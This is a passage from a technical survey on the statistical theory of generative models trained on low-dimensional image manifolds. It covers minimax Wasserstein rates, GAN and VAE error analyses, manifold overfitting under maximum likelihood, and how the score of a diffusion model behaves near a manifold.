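The coin-toss densities jump in the middle of every cell, and a limit on the density's derivatives rules out such jumps. If the density has smoothness α, a bump of width h can be at most about h^α high. Wider bumps can be higher, but more examples fall on them. A region of width h contains about nh^d examples, and random variation in that number hides relative changes of up to about 1/√(nh^d). The largest bump that stays hidden therefore satisfies h^α = 1/√(nh^d), which gives h = n^(−1/(2α+d)). A share of about h^α of the probability is then wrong by a distance of about h, so the error is of order

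h^(α+1) = n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)).

For α = 0, this rate is n^(−1/d), as in the previous argument. As α grows, the rate approaches n^(−1/2), which is how fast the average of n measurements converges to its expected value.

Smoothing the data attains this rate. The method moves a stored example a random distance of about h along the manifold before returning it. For α above 1, some smoothing weights must be negative, so this description is only approximate. Divol shows that smoothing causes an error of order h^(α+1) and that random fluctuations add an error of order h^(1−d/2)/√n. The two errors are equal at the same h as above. If the manifold is unknown, Divol first estimates it by fitting polynomial patches to the examples and obtains the same rate.

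The theorem requires a compact manifold without boundary whose reach is above some fixed minimum. The density on the manifold must stay between two fixed positive limits. The manifold must also have at least α + 1 derivatives, because otherwise the smoothness of the density would depend on the choice of coordinates. The examples may lie slightly off the manifold in normal directions, which adds an error about as large as the displacement.

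Tang and Yang (2022), in *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses*, separate the error into a part for the density and a part for the manifold. If the manifold has β derivatives, with β at least α + 1, and d is greater than 2, the minimax error is of the order of the larger of

n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)) and n^(−β/d),

apart from logarithmic factors. The n^(−β/d) term is the error from not knowing where the manifold is. For W₁ it is never the larger of the two. With d = 26, α = 3 and β = 4, for example, the exponents are 0.125 for the density and 0.154 for the manifold. Learning how often each kind of image occurs is therefore harder, in this worst-case sense, than learning which images are possible.

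These results show what rates are possible in principle, but the estimators that attain them may not be practical. One of Tang and Yang's estimators works without d, α or β being specified in advance, but their construction searches over all functions with a given number of bounded derivatives. *Integral Probability Metrics on submanifolds* (2024) describes their estimator as theoretical and constructs another that attains the rate up to logarithmic factors. Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024) point out in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* that drawing samples from Divol's estimator requires a computationally intensive random simulation.

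### Locating the manifold

Statisticians usually measure the error of an estimated manifold by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. Unlike W₁, it doesn't weight errors by probability, so a single misplaced bump counts in full no matter how unlikely the data are to fall there.

*Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation* (Aamari and Levrard, 2017) proves a minimax rate of n^(−β/d), up to a logarithmic factor, for data exactly on a manifold with β derivatives. The method fits a polynomial of degree β − 1 to the neighbours of each example. These neighbours are about n^(−1/d) away, and the polynomial's error is about that distance raised to the power β, which gives the rate. The ambient dimension D does not affect the rate. With β = 2 and d = 26, halving the error takes 8,192 times as many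 examples.

Aamari and Levrard also show why the reach needs a lower limit. Without one, two sheets of the manifold can pass so close together that no method can tell which sheet determines the tangent directions at a given point. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case error in the tangent directions then stays at 1/2 or more for every n, however smooth each sheet is.

Noise slows estimation. *Minimax Manifold Estimation* (Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues, 2010) assumes that each example is displaced at random, perpendicular to the manifold, by less than the reach, and obtains a rate of n^(−2/(2+d)). The lower bound comes from comparing a flat sheet with the same sheet after a bump of height γ is added. Because the reach limits how sharply the sheet can bend, the bump must be about √γ wide, so its d-dimensional area is about γ^(d/2). The distributions of the noisy data then differ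 by only about γ · γ^(d/2), and n examples can reveal the bump only if n times this difference is at least about 1. Setting the product equal to 1 gives γ = n^(−2/(2+d)).

The estimator that attains this rate serves only to prove that the rate is attainable. Genovese and colleagues also offer a very simple estimator, but they guarantee only that its error is at most a constant times (log n / n)^(1/D). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072, this expression is still 0.997.

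Locating the manifold is much harder when every coordinate has Gaussian noise, which is a fair model of sensor noise. *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss* (2011) proves that no method's error can then shrink faster than order 1/log n, where n is the number of examples. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from 60,000 to 3.6 billion.

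This limit applies to recovering the clean manifold behind noisy data. Training a generative model to reproduce photographs together with their noise is easier. In Weed and Bach's theorem on data within a distance ε of a d-dimensional set, the n^(−1/d) rate holds until n reaches about (3ε)^(−d). If ε is 1% of the data's width and d = 26, this threshold is about 4 × 10³⁹ examples, so the noise would not change the rate at any realistic sample size.

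### How many more examples

Pope and colleagues' estimates of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension d range from 26 to 43. At the rate n^(−1/d), halving the error takes 2^d times as many examples, which is about 67 million times as many for d = 26 and about 9 trillion for d = 43. At the smooth rate, it takes 2^((2α+d)/(α+1)) times as many. For α = 10, that is about 18 times as many for d = 26 and 53 for d = 43. The table includes other values of α and the two conflicting estimates for MNIST, 13 and 130.

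| Intrinsic dimension d | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 181 | 27 | 8 |
| 26 | 67 million | 16,384 | 256 | 18 |
| 43 | 8.8 trillion | 5.9 million | 4,871 | 53 |
| 130 | 1.4 × 10³⁹ | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 17 billion | 12,700 |

Low dimension alone therefore does not make the rates practical, and neither does smoothness alone. If the data filled all 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture, the density would need about 69,000 bounded derivatives to reduce the factor to 18.

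Estimators of intrinsic dimension do not measure α, so it is unclear how smooth the distribution of real images is. With α = 10, the manifold needs at least 11 derivatives, and there are reasons to doubt that image manifolds have that many. The cone formed by the teapot photographs is not even a manifold at its tip, where the lamp goes out. When an object with a hard edge slides across a pixel, the pixel's value changes steadily and then abruptly stops changing, which puts a kink in the surface unless lens blur rounds it off. The lower limit on the density is also doubtful, since some kinds of photograph are extremely rare.

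However, minimax rates describe the worst distribution in a class, and real images may be much easier to learn. If a distribution belongs to a known family with a fixed number of unknown parameters, the error typically falls as n^(−1/2) whatever the value of d. The table shows that a low d isn't enough to explain why image models succeed, but it doesn't show that ImageNet is unlearnable.

### What the constants hide

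A rate gives the error only up to a constant factor, which may depend on everything except n. Weed and Bach give an explicit constant for the empirical distribution. For suitable data with a diameter of at most 1, their bound on the W₁ error is about 54 · n^(−1/d). The W₁ distance between any two distributions on such data is at most 1, so for d = 26 the bound is informative only when n exceeds 54²⁶, or about 10⁴⁵. The true error at ordinary sample sizes is surely much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not prove this.

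The constant depends partly on the volume of the manifold. Doubling the volume doubles the number of examples needed to keep the same spacing between neighbours. If each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had its own surface of equal size, covering them all as densely as a single one would take 1,000 times as many images. With d = 26, this thousandfold increase in volume would raise the error at a fixed n by only about 30%.

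The reach matters because the fast rates depend on the manifold being nearly flat over the distance between neighbouring points. Aamari and Levrard prove their rate only for samples large enough that the neighbourhoods used for fitting are narrower than an eighth of the reach. On a 26-dimensional sphere, whose reach equals its radius, a sample would need about 4 × 10²⁴ points before a typical point had another within that distance. The condition may not be necessary in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee the fast rate for a dataset of ordinary size.

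A bound with the optimal exponent of n can still depend heavily on D through its constant factor. Azangulov and colleagues describe an earlier bound of this kind for diffusion models, of order D^(α+d/2) · n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)). For D = 150,528, α = 10 and d = 26, the factor in D is about 10¹¹⁹, and the bound falls below 1 only when n reaches about 10⁴⁹⁸. Their own bound depends on D only logarithmically. Divol's constants do not depend on D, but they do depend on the reach, the limits on the density and the sizes of the derivatives.

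### Copying attains the slow rate

The empirical distribution already attains the rate n^(−1/d), so proving that a model learns at this rate does not show that it does better than copying its training set. For example, the bound that Chakraborty and colleagues prove for diffusion models has the same exponent as their bound for the empirical distribution. This exponent does not depend on D.

A guarantee at the faster, smooth rate does exclude pure copying once n is large enough. Every distribution confined to the training examples has an error of at least a constant times n^(−1/d), so a model with a much smaller error must put probability elsewhere. The optimal amount of smoothing roughly indicates how far from the examples that probability must spread. If we ignore all constants and take ImageNet's 1.28 million images, d = 26 and α = 10, the smoothing around each image would cover a region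 containing about 450 others.

GANs are usually trained to reduce the distance between the generated samples and the training examples, so a sufficiently flexible generator does best by copying the examples. Tang and Yang instead compare the generated samples with a smoothed version of the training data, which uses the density's smoothness and reduces overfitting.

Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution*, keep the training examples as the target but restrict the generator. The generator g turns d random numbers u, each between 0 and 1, into an image. A second network, h, tries to recover u from the image, and the training loss includes the penalty

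λ · E‖h(g(u)) − u‖²,

where λ sets its weight and h may not stretch distances by more than a factor L. The penalty does not measure closeness to the training data directly. It discourages copying because a generator that copies must turn many different inputs into nearly the same image, and h could not then tell them apart.

If h recovers u perfectly, the generator can produce near copies only so often. Images within a distance r of a training image must come from inputs within a distance Lr of a single point. For n training images, these inputs fill a volume of at most n · V · (Lr)^d, where V is the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball. If r is chosen so that this bound equals 1/2, then r is of order n^(−1/d), and at least half of the generated images are more than r away from every training image. Vardanyan and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution is at least this far, up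 to a constant, from every distribution on the training points. They also prove that its error is at most of order n^(−1/d) if the true distribution comes from a generator of the same kind. Apart from constants, no model with that accuracy could be further from the training set, because the true distribution is only about n^(−1/d) away from it.

A perfect inverse also restricts the generator's outputs to a set that can be continuously deformed into a cube, which rules out spheres and separate pieces for separate classes. A finite λ loosens both this restriction and the guarantee, and in the simplest case the proof requires λ to grow at least as fast as n^(1/d). The guarantee also weakens as L increases, and the user has to choose d.

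Vardanyan and colleagues tested the penalty on a two-dimensional spiral, MNIST and CIFAR-10 with λ = 0, 1, 4 and 8. The penalty did not visibly reduce the quality of the generated images. They could not tell whether it reduced copying, because they saw no copying even at λ = 0.

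## Theory for GANs, variational autoencoders and normalizing flows

The minimax rates describe the best possible method, but actual generative models are networks of limited size, and each kind is trained to reduce a particular loss. For GANs, theory confirms that the rate at which the error falls can depend on the intrinsic dimension d instead of the ambient dimension D. For models trained to maximise likelihood, low-dimensional data cause a problem that more examples do not solve.

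### Sources of error in a GAN

The Wasserstein GAN, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains its generator to reduce W₁ itself. It relies on a second formula for the distance,

W₁(μ, ν) = sup [ E f(X) − E f(Y) ],

where X comes from μ, Y comes from ν, and the supremum runs over all functions f that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that f never changes by more than the distance moved. For two parallel segments a distance δ apart, the best f measures how far a point lies from the second segment towards the first, and the formula gives δ. In the GAN, the discriminator (the network that tells real images from generated ones) takes the place of f. Training raises its output on real images and lowers it on generated ones.

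Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions*, split the GAN's error into parts. Let P be the true distribution, Pₙ the empirical distribution of the n training examples and Q the distribution of the generated images. Then

W₁(P, Q) ≤ W₁(P, Pₙ) + W₁(Pₙ, Q).

The first term is the sampling error. The discriminator measures only an approximation of the second, because a finite network cannot reproduce every function f. If it can match each f to within η, it underestimates the distance by at most 2η. Training then reduces the measured distance as far as the generator's architecture and the optimiser allow. The total is therefore at most

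sampling error + 2η + generator error + optimisation error.

The sampling error is the error of the empirical distribution. For d above 2, it is of order n^(−1/d), with the intrinsic dimension d replacing the ambient dimension D.

The generator error is easy to remove because it measures how far the generated images are from the training examples, not from the true distribution. Huang and colleagues show that a generator with roughly as many weights as there are examples can reproduce those examples as closely as desired. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models*, object that such a proof relies on memorisation and therefore explains little about new images.

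The discriminator needs to be larger. For data that may fill all D dimensions, Huang and colleagues use a discriminator whose width times depth is about √n, which is enough for an error of n^(−1/D). If η keeps falling at the same rate as the network grows, reducing it to n^(−1/d) takes a width times depth of about n^(D/2d). For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 26, that is about 4 × 10²⁷⁷. The discriminator's size therefore still depends on D, even when the number of examples needed depends on d.

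*On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models*, by Saptarshi Chakraborty and Peter Bartlett, partly solves this problem. They prove that a network needs only about ε^(−d) weights to approximate a Lipschitz function with an average error of ε over the data. However, a discriminator must also evaluate generated images that lie off the manifold, and accuracy on real data doesn't guarantee accuracy there. Their GAN theorem avoids this issue by assuming an ideal discriminator.

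The distance measured by a discriminator network can be small even when two distributions are not close, according to a 2017 result by Arora and colleagues cited in Yang (2022), *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks*. A GAN could therefore omit whole kinds of photograph without a visible rise in its loss.

### GAN rates compared

*Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination* (Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan, 2020) assumes that the data come from a d-dimensional cube through one smooth map, and that d is known. If the map stretches distances by at most a factor L, then n examples are at most L times as far from their distribution as n random points are from the uniform distribution on the cube. This gives a sampling error of order L · n^(−1/d). The examples may also have noise of average size σ, and a share ε of them may be arbitrary outliers. Moving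 the noisy examples back to the manifold adds at most σ to the distance, and moving the outliers adds at most ε times the diameter of the data space.

| Result | Assumption about the data | Meaning of d | W₁ error for d > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreuder and colleagues | One smooth image of a cube, plus noise and outliers | Number of inputs to the map | n^(−1/d) |
| Huang and colleagues | Any distribution on a bounded low-dimensional set | Minkowski dimension | n^(−1/d) · log n |
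| Chakraborty and Bartlett | Any distribution in a D-dimensional cube | Upper Wasserstein dimension | n^(−1/d) |

The assumptions become weaker from top to bottom. Chakraborty and Bartlett obtain the guarantee of Huang and colleagues as a special case. The stricter assumption made by Schreuder and colleagues has the advantage that no generator can return only the stored examples, because their generators are continuous and the outputs of each form a connected set.

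All three exponents equal that of the empirical distribution, so none of these theorems shows an advantage over copying the training data. The theorems also either ignore the optimisation error or leave it as an unknown term.

Chakraborty and Bartlett prove a slower rate for bidirectional GANs, which also train an encoder to map each image back to the ℓ random numbers that would generate it. The error is measured on pairs of an image and its random numbers, and its upper bound is about n^(−1/(d+ℓ)). With d = 26 and ℓ = 128, halving the bound takes about 2 × 10⁴⁶ times as many examples, compared with 67 million times as many for an ordinary GAN. Bidirectional GANs may do better than this bound.

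### How long the code must be

The generator's input is a list of m random numbers, called the code. A code longer than the data's intrinsic dimension d causes no difficulty in principle, because the first layer can discard the extra numbers. A code shorter than d seems inadequate, because a Lipschitz generator cannot raise the dimension. For example, the outputs from a one-number code form a curve, which covers none of a surface's area.

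But a curve can pass close to every point of a surface. If it zigzags across a square of width 1 in N parallel passes, every point of the square is within about 1/(2N) of it, so the Wasserstein distance to the uniform distribution on the square can be equally small. The curve is about N long, so the generator's output must move about N times as fast as its input. In a 13-dimensional cube, a curve with passes spaced 0.1 apart would need about 10¹² of them.

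Wang and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. For any smooth compact d-dimensional manifold without boundary, and any density on it bounded below by a positive constant, a network with a code of any length m can approximate the distribution to within any ε in W₁. Earlier work by Dahal and colleagues needed a code of d + 1 numbers, using the extra one to join local patches of the manifold. When m is d or less, the network width in the new theorem grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε, which Wang and colleagues call super-exponential.

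They also trained small networks on simple shapes, including a cylinder like the one formed by the teapot photographs. The last column follows from the layer sizes they report.

| Target | Numbers in the code | Hidden layers | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 2 of 10 units | 162 |
| Square | 1 | 5 of 200 units | 162,000 |
| Cylinder | 2 | 3 of 25 units | 1,450 |
| Cylinder | 1 | 7 of 250 units | 378,000 |
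| Cube | 3 | 3 of 128 units | 34,000 |
| Cube | 2 | 4 of 256 units | 199,000 |
| Cube | 1 | 5 of 256 units | 264,000 |

These are sizes that worked, not the smallest possible sizes. The super-exponential width is also only an upper bound, and Wang and colleagues leave lower bounds open. It is probably too pessimistic. About ε^(−d) well-placed points come within ε of the distribution, and by the result of Huang and colleagues a one-number code and about ε^(−d) weights suffice to reproduce those points. That is a huge number at d = 26, but only a fixed power of 1/ε. (Their construction does not cap the size of individual weights, as Wang and colleagues' does.)

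The short code works only because the Wasserstein distance can be small even when the generated and target distributions do not overlap. Yang proves that a code shorter than d cannot approximate the target at all under f-divergences, which include the total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wang and colleagues advise practitioners that overestimating d is usually safer than underestimating it.

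### Why maximum likelihood fails on low-dimensional data

Normalizing flows and most other models with an explicit density learn by maximum likelihood, which means raising the average log density of the training examples. VAEs raise a lower bound on it. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, show what can go wrong with an example on a line. The data take the value −1 with probability 0.3 and +1 with probability 0.7. The model is a mixture of two Gaussians centred on these values, with weights λ and 1 − λ and a shared width σ. When σ is small, the average log density is

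0.3 log λ + 0.7 log(1 − λ) − log σ + constant.

The first two terms add up to −0.61 with the correct weight, λ = 0.3, and to −1.19 with λ = 0.8, which is 0.58 lower. Halving σ adds log 2, or about 0.69, so a model with badly wrong weights and half the width has a higher likelihood than a model with the correct weights and the original width. The likelihood has no maximum because σ can be arbitrarily small.

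In D dimensions the effect is much stronger. Suppose a model spreads probability along the manifold with density q and adds Gaussian noise of small width σ. Its log density at a point x on the manifold is about

log q(x) − (D − d) log σ + constant,

the relation on which the LIDL estimator is based. For MNIST, with D = 784 and d = 13, halving σ adds 771 × log 2, or about 534 nats per example. (A nat is the unit of log density when the logarithms are natural.)

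An error along the manifold lowers the average log density very little by comparison. Suppose the ten digits are equally common, but the model generates a 1 in 99% of cases and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other nine. This lowers the average log density by 3.8 nats, which making the model 0.5% thinner would offset.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this manifold overfitting. They prove that for any smooth distribution on the manifold, whether or not it matches the data distribution, some sequence of models converges to it while the models' densities grow without limit at every point of the manifold. Other sequences raise the likelihood without limit but do not converge to any distribution. The 2022 proof assumes a manifold described by analytic functions, but the 2024 survey by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues extends it to all smooth manifolds.

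Unlike ordinary overfitting, manifold overfitting doesn't show up as a low likelihood on test images, because those images lie on the same manifold as the training images and get the same high densities. It can also persist with unlimited data, since the model doesn't need to memorise any example.

The theorem does not prove that training must end at a wrong distribution. At any fixed σ, the correct weights in the two-point example still have the highest likelihood, so an optimiser that kept the weights correct while σ shrank would learn the correct distribution. In practice, training can fail to do this. When Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a VAE on the two-point data and rounded its outputs to −1 or +1, the probability of +1 was 0.53 instead of 0.7. An energy-based model, which learns a density up to a constant factor, correctly learned the circle on which the data lay but put the highest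 density at the top instead of on the right.

Even a model that learns the correct distribution has unstable densities. The survey proves that if ordinary densities approach a distribution on a set of zero volume, they must become arbitrarily large near the set and come arbitrarily close to zero almost everywhere else. No penalty in the loss can prevent this without preventing the model from learning the distribution. In a normalizing flow, the inverse network has to stretch directions normal to the set by about 1/σ. The survey connects this with a 2021 finding by Behrmann and colleagues that trained flows, which are invertible by design, can fail to invert numerically.

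Models that treat pixel values as whole numbers avoid manifold overfitting because they assign probabilities instead of densities. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood is bounded. According to the survey, this helps explain why the best VAEs for images use discrete pixel values. Language models that predict one token at a time avoid manifold overfitting for the same reason.

### What variational autoencoders recover

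*Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019), by Bin Dai and David Wipf, analyses VAEs whose decoder adds Gaussian noise with a learned variance γ. Dai and Wipf assume that the manifold can be smoothly flattened onto d-dimensional space and that the code has at least d numbers. Under these and some milder conditions, the best value of the training objective keeps improving as γ falls, and reconstruction becomes perfect in the limit. This requires only d of the code's numbers, and the others can carry pure noise. That offers an explanation for posterior collapse, a familiar problem in which a VAE leaves part of its code unused. *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, by Zheng, He and colleagues, later formalised this explanation.

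A rough count shows why d numbers are best. The training loss contains the term (D/2) log γ, which falls without limit as γ shrinks. To keep the reconstruction error near γ, each code number in use must be accurate to about √γ, which adds −½ log γ to the loss. With k numbers in use, the total is

½ (D − k) log γ.

This falls fastest when k is as small as perfect reconstruction allows, which is k = d.

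From this, Dai and Wipf conjectured that VAE training finds the manifold, but not necessarily the distribution on it. Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*, prove the conjecture when the encoder and decoder are linear. They attribute this success to how gradient descent moves through the possible solutions, not to the loss alone. With nonlinear networks, they show that training frequently finds a higher-dimensional manifold that contains the true one.

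The count above suggests why the loss does little to prevent this. If a VAE for MNIST uses 20 code numbers when d = 13, halving the decoder's noise √γ gains 530 nats per example, compared with 534 if it used only 13. The number of active code dimensions in a trained VAE is therefore an unreliable estimate of d.

### Adding noise to the data

Adding Gaussian noise to every training image gives the data an ordinary density, but the model then learns the noisy distribution. If the noise is too weak, the density is still sharply peaked and hard to learn. Stronger noise hides the manifold's finer structure.

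Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, analyze this trade-off for maximum likelihood, building on earlier work by Chae and colleagues. For data with little or no noise of their own, they add noise of standard deviation n^(−(α+1)/(2(α+1+d))), where α is the smoothness of the density, and prove that the W₁ error is of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 26, α = 3 and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this standard deviation is about 0.49 for data scaled to width 1, ignoring constants. Halving the error takes about 33,000 times as many examples, compared with 256 times at the minimax rate.

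### Learning the codes first

Two-step methods remove the mismatch in dimension. An autoencoder first learns a short code for each image, and a second model then learns the distribution of the codes by maximum likelihood. To generate an image, one draws a code from the second model and decodes it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the true distribution if the autoencoder rebuilds every image perfectly and the second model matches the codes' distribution. If the networks are smooth, the codes have length d and the density along the manifold is positive, then the codes also have an ordinary density, so the second step avoids manifold overfitting.

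If the code is longer than d, an ordinary autoencoder may place the codes on a thin set again. A VAE can avoid this because its encoder fills the unused code numbers with noise. Dai and Wipf's two-stage VAE therefore requires only that the code have at least d numbers. They found that training both stages together does not generally help, and that the average result of doing so was no better than that of the first VAE alone.

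Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues compared the approaches on images, using 20-dimensional codes for all of them. The scores are Fréchet inception distances averaged over three runs, and lower is better.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 197 | 189 | 312 | 270 |
| Larger VAE | 184 | 179 | 300 | 258 |
| Larger VAE, noise added to data | 186 | 183 | 302 | 258 |
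| VAE and flow, trained together | 163 | 159 | 253 | 262 |
| VAE, then flow | 70 | 73 | 53 | 175 |
| Larger autoregressive model | 99 | 73 | 168 | 163 |
| Larger autoregressive model, noise added to data | 35 | 23 | 149 | 136 |
| Autoencoder, then autoregressive model | 72 | 76 | 60 | 187 |

In the rows that combine a VAE with a flow, training the two together by maximum likelihood gave much worse scores than training one after the other, as manifold overfitting would predict. Added noise did not help the VAE, but it improved the autoregressive model on all four datasets, and the noisy version beat the two-step version on three of them. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues conclude that two-step models consistently do better. The autoregressive results contradict this, although the researchers flag some of the scores as unreliable.

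The autoencoder limits what the second step can achieve. On CIFAR-10, four second models trained on the VAE's codes all scored between 175 and 182, so the VAE probably limited the scores. The codes are 20 numbers long, which matches the Levina–Bickel estimates of d, but that is too short even for digits if FLIPD's estimate of about 130 for MNIST is closer to the truth.

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, also work in two steps, with a diffusion model as the second. The survey proves that two-step models minimise an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution, sometimes with an added penalty, and that the bound can become exact at the optimum. A simple bound of this type follows from the triangle inequality. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor L, then

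W₁(true images, generated images) ≤ E‖X − X̂‖ + L · W₁(true codes, generated codes),

where X̂ is the reconstruction of the image X. The first term is the cost of replacing each real image with its reconstruction, and the second is the error in the codes, magnified by the decoder.

This explains why a good autoencoder and a good model of its codes together make a good image model. The autoencoder doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to model the codes, because an encoder that loses no information leaves the intrinsic dimension d unchanged. Stable Diffusion's codes have 16,384 numbers, probably far more than d, so they may also lie near a lower-dimensional set. A diffusion model can handle such a set, but maximum likelihood could fail on it again.

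### Disconnected and crossing manifolds

If real images fall into two separate groups, such as photographs of teapots and of bicycles, a continuous generator with a connected set of codes must produce some invalid images. Nearby codes produce similar invalid images, so the generator produces invalid images with positive probability.

The probability of generating an image between two separate groups can be small if the generator is steep. If the code is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the generator stretches distances by at most L, then crossing a gap of width Δ takes a code interval of length at least Δ/L. With Δ = 1 and L = 100, at least 1% of the generated images fall in the gap. If the groups are equally common, this can add as little as 0.0025 to the W₁ error, since an invalid image is on average Δ/4 from the nearer group. Users might well notice one invalid image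 in a hundred, even though it has little effect on the W₁ error used in the theorems.

Martinez and colleagues extend the theory to stratified data, here a union of manifolds that may cross. Their generator uses one code number, w, to choose the manifold. For example, suppose 70% of the photographs in a dataset show teapots and the rest show bicycles. A w below 0.7 selects the teapot map, which uses two further code numbers for the angle and the brightness. A larger w selects the bicycle map, which also uses a third for the front wheel if it can turn. Several maps may share one manifold if a single map cannot cover it.

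The exact selector jumps at w = 0.7, and a continuous network can only approximate this jump with a steep slope. The approximation is wrong on a short interval of w, but its average squared error can be as small as desired, and the selector needs few weights.

For a diffusion model trained on stratified data without noise, Martinez and colleagues prove that the W₁ error is at most of the order of the largest of the terms

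n^(−(α_k+1)/(2α_k+d_k)),

apart from logarithmic factors and a minimum of n^(−1/2). Here d_k is the dimension of the k-th manifold and α_k the smoothness of the density on it. Each term is the minimax rate for one manifold alone, so the hardest manifold determines the speed, and crossings do not slow it. The reach of the whole set is zero at a crossing, which earlier theorems did not allow. Martinez and colleagues explain that errors in the shape near a crossing matter little because the Wasserstein distance is relatively insensitive to the exact location of the support.

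They also show that noise in the data can make the noisy distribution faster to learn, with a rate of n^(−1/2) if the noise level stays fixed as n grows. But the bound includes the factor σ^(1−d/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. At σ = 0.01 and d = 26 this factor is 10²⁴, so the faster rate has no practical value until n exceeds about 10⁴⁸.

Martinez and colleagues also prove that the normal-bundle estimate, computed from a diffusion model's score, converges to the dimension of the manifold containing a given point. This holds if the point is away from any crossing and the learned score becomes accurate fast enough.

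Their assumptions still exclude some features that real images probably have. Each manifold must be smooth and without edges, which rules out the cone that the teapot photographs form when the lamp fades to black. The number of manifolds is fixed, and each must have at least a fixed share of the probability. A photograph collection with many rare subjects fits these two assumptions poorly, because new kinds of picture keep appearing as it grows.

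## Theory for diffusion models

Diffusion models avoid the main problem with maximum likelihood because they train on data with added noise. As the noise shrinks, though, the score increasingly reflects the data's low dimension. Theorems about diffusion models therefore start from the form of the score near a manifold.

### The score near a curved manifold

For flat Gaussian data, the score pulls hardest along the axes on which the data do not vary. On a curved manifold these directions change from place to place. Let σ be the noise in each coordinate, π(x) the point of the manifold nearest to a noisy image x, and p the density along the manifold. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, prove that for small σ

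s(x) = −(x − π(x))/σ² + ∇ log p(π(x)) + C(x) + O(σ²),

where C(x) depends on how the manifold curves. (Their version has a further bounded term, because the usual noising process also shrinks the image slightly.) The formula holds for points within half the reach of a smooth, compact manifold without boundary, if the density has four derivatives and stays between two positive limits.

The first term points directly towards the manifold and grows as 1/σ². The other two, which account for the density and the curvature, stay bounded. For example, suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, with a density at angle θ proportional to 1 + ½ cos θ, so that they are densest on the right. For a point 0.1 above the top of the circle, the first term has size 10 at σ = 0.1 and 1,000 at σ = 0.01. The density term points to the right and has size 0.45 at both noise levels. The curvature term also has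 size 0.45 at both levels, but it points inwards because a point inside the circle has more of the circle close to it than a point the same distance outside.

The first term is enough to locate the manifold. Multiplying the score by σ² and adding x gives π(x), up to an error of order σ². Even a poor estimate of the score is good enough for this, because an error of size e in the score moves the estimated point by only σ²e. At σ = 0.01, an error of 10 moves it by 0.001.

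The density is harder to learn because it contributes so little to the training loss, which averages the squared error of the score. In the circle example at σ = 0.01, the squared score averages about 10,000. A network with exactly the right pull that ignores the density has an average squared error of only 0.13. A network with the right density term and a pull 0.4% too weak has about the same loss, although it is nearly perfect and the first network has lost all information about how often each point occurs. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Li and colleagues as showing more generally that recovering the distribution takes a much more accurate score than recovering the manifold. The minimax rates also imply that the density is the harder part to learn. Huang, Han and colleagues use this difference in a training method that learns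 the pull first, described in the next section.

On a flat subspace, movement towards the data and movement along it are independent. Zhang and colleagues show that curvature couples them, and they bound this interaction in proportion to the point's distance from the manifold divided by the reach. This distance can be large in high dimensions, because noise of σ in each coordinate moves an image by about σ√D. For ImageNet's 150,528 pixel values, noisy images stay within the reach only if σ is less than about 1/388 of it. At higher noise levels there may be no single nearest point on the manifold, so Zhang and colleagues write the score as a weighted average over flat patches that approximate the manifold. Each weight is the probability that the noisy image came from that patch.

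### Why sampling stops early

The pull toward the data is infinite at zero noise. Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023) point out in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* that the training loss would then generally be infinite for any neural network. Training and sampling therefore stop at a small positive noise level, and the generated images keep that noise.

In the theorems, denoising stops when the leftover noise is no larger than the error from having only n examples. For a density of smoothness α, this noise level σ is about n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)). With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, d = 26 and α = 3, σ is 0.26 if we ignore constants, which is far too much noise to leave in a picture. *Linear Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Potaptchik, Azangulov and Deligiannidis, 2024) adds a geometric condition. The leftover noise should be smaller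 than the scale on which the manifold looks flat, because more noise would smooth away the manifold's bends.

### From full-dimensional data to a flat subspace

Oko and colleagues were the first to prove that a diffusion model can come close to the minimax rate. They assume that the data density has smoothness α on a D-dimensional cube, is bounded above and below, and is very smooth near the cube's boundary. They also assume that the network exactly minimises the score-matching loss over the training set.

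The proof uses the fact that adding noise acts linearly on a density. If the density is a sum of simple bumps, the noisy density is the same sum with each bump blurred. A small network can compute each blurred bump at every noise level, so a network with roughly as many weights as there are bumps can approximate the score.

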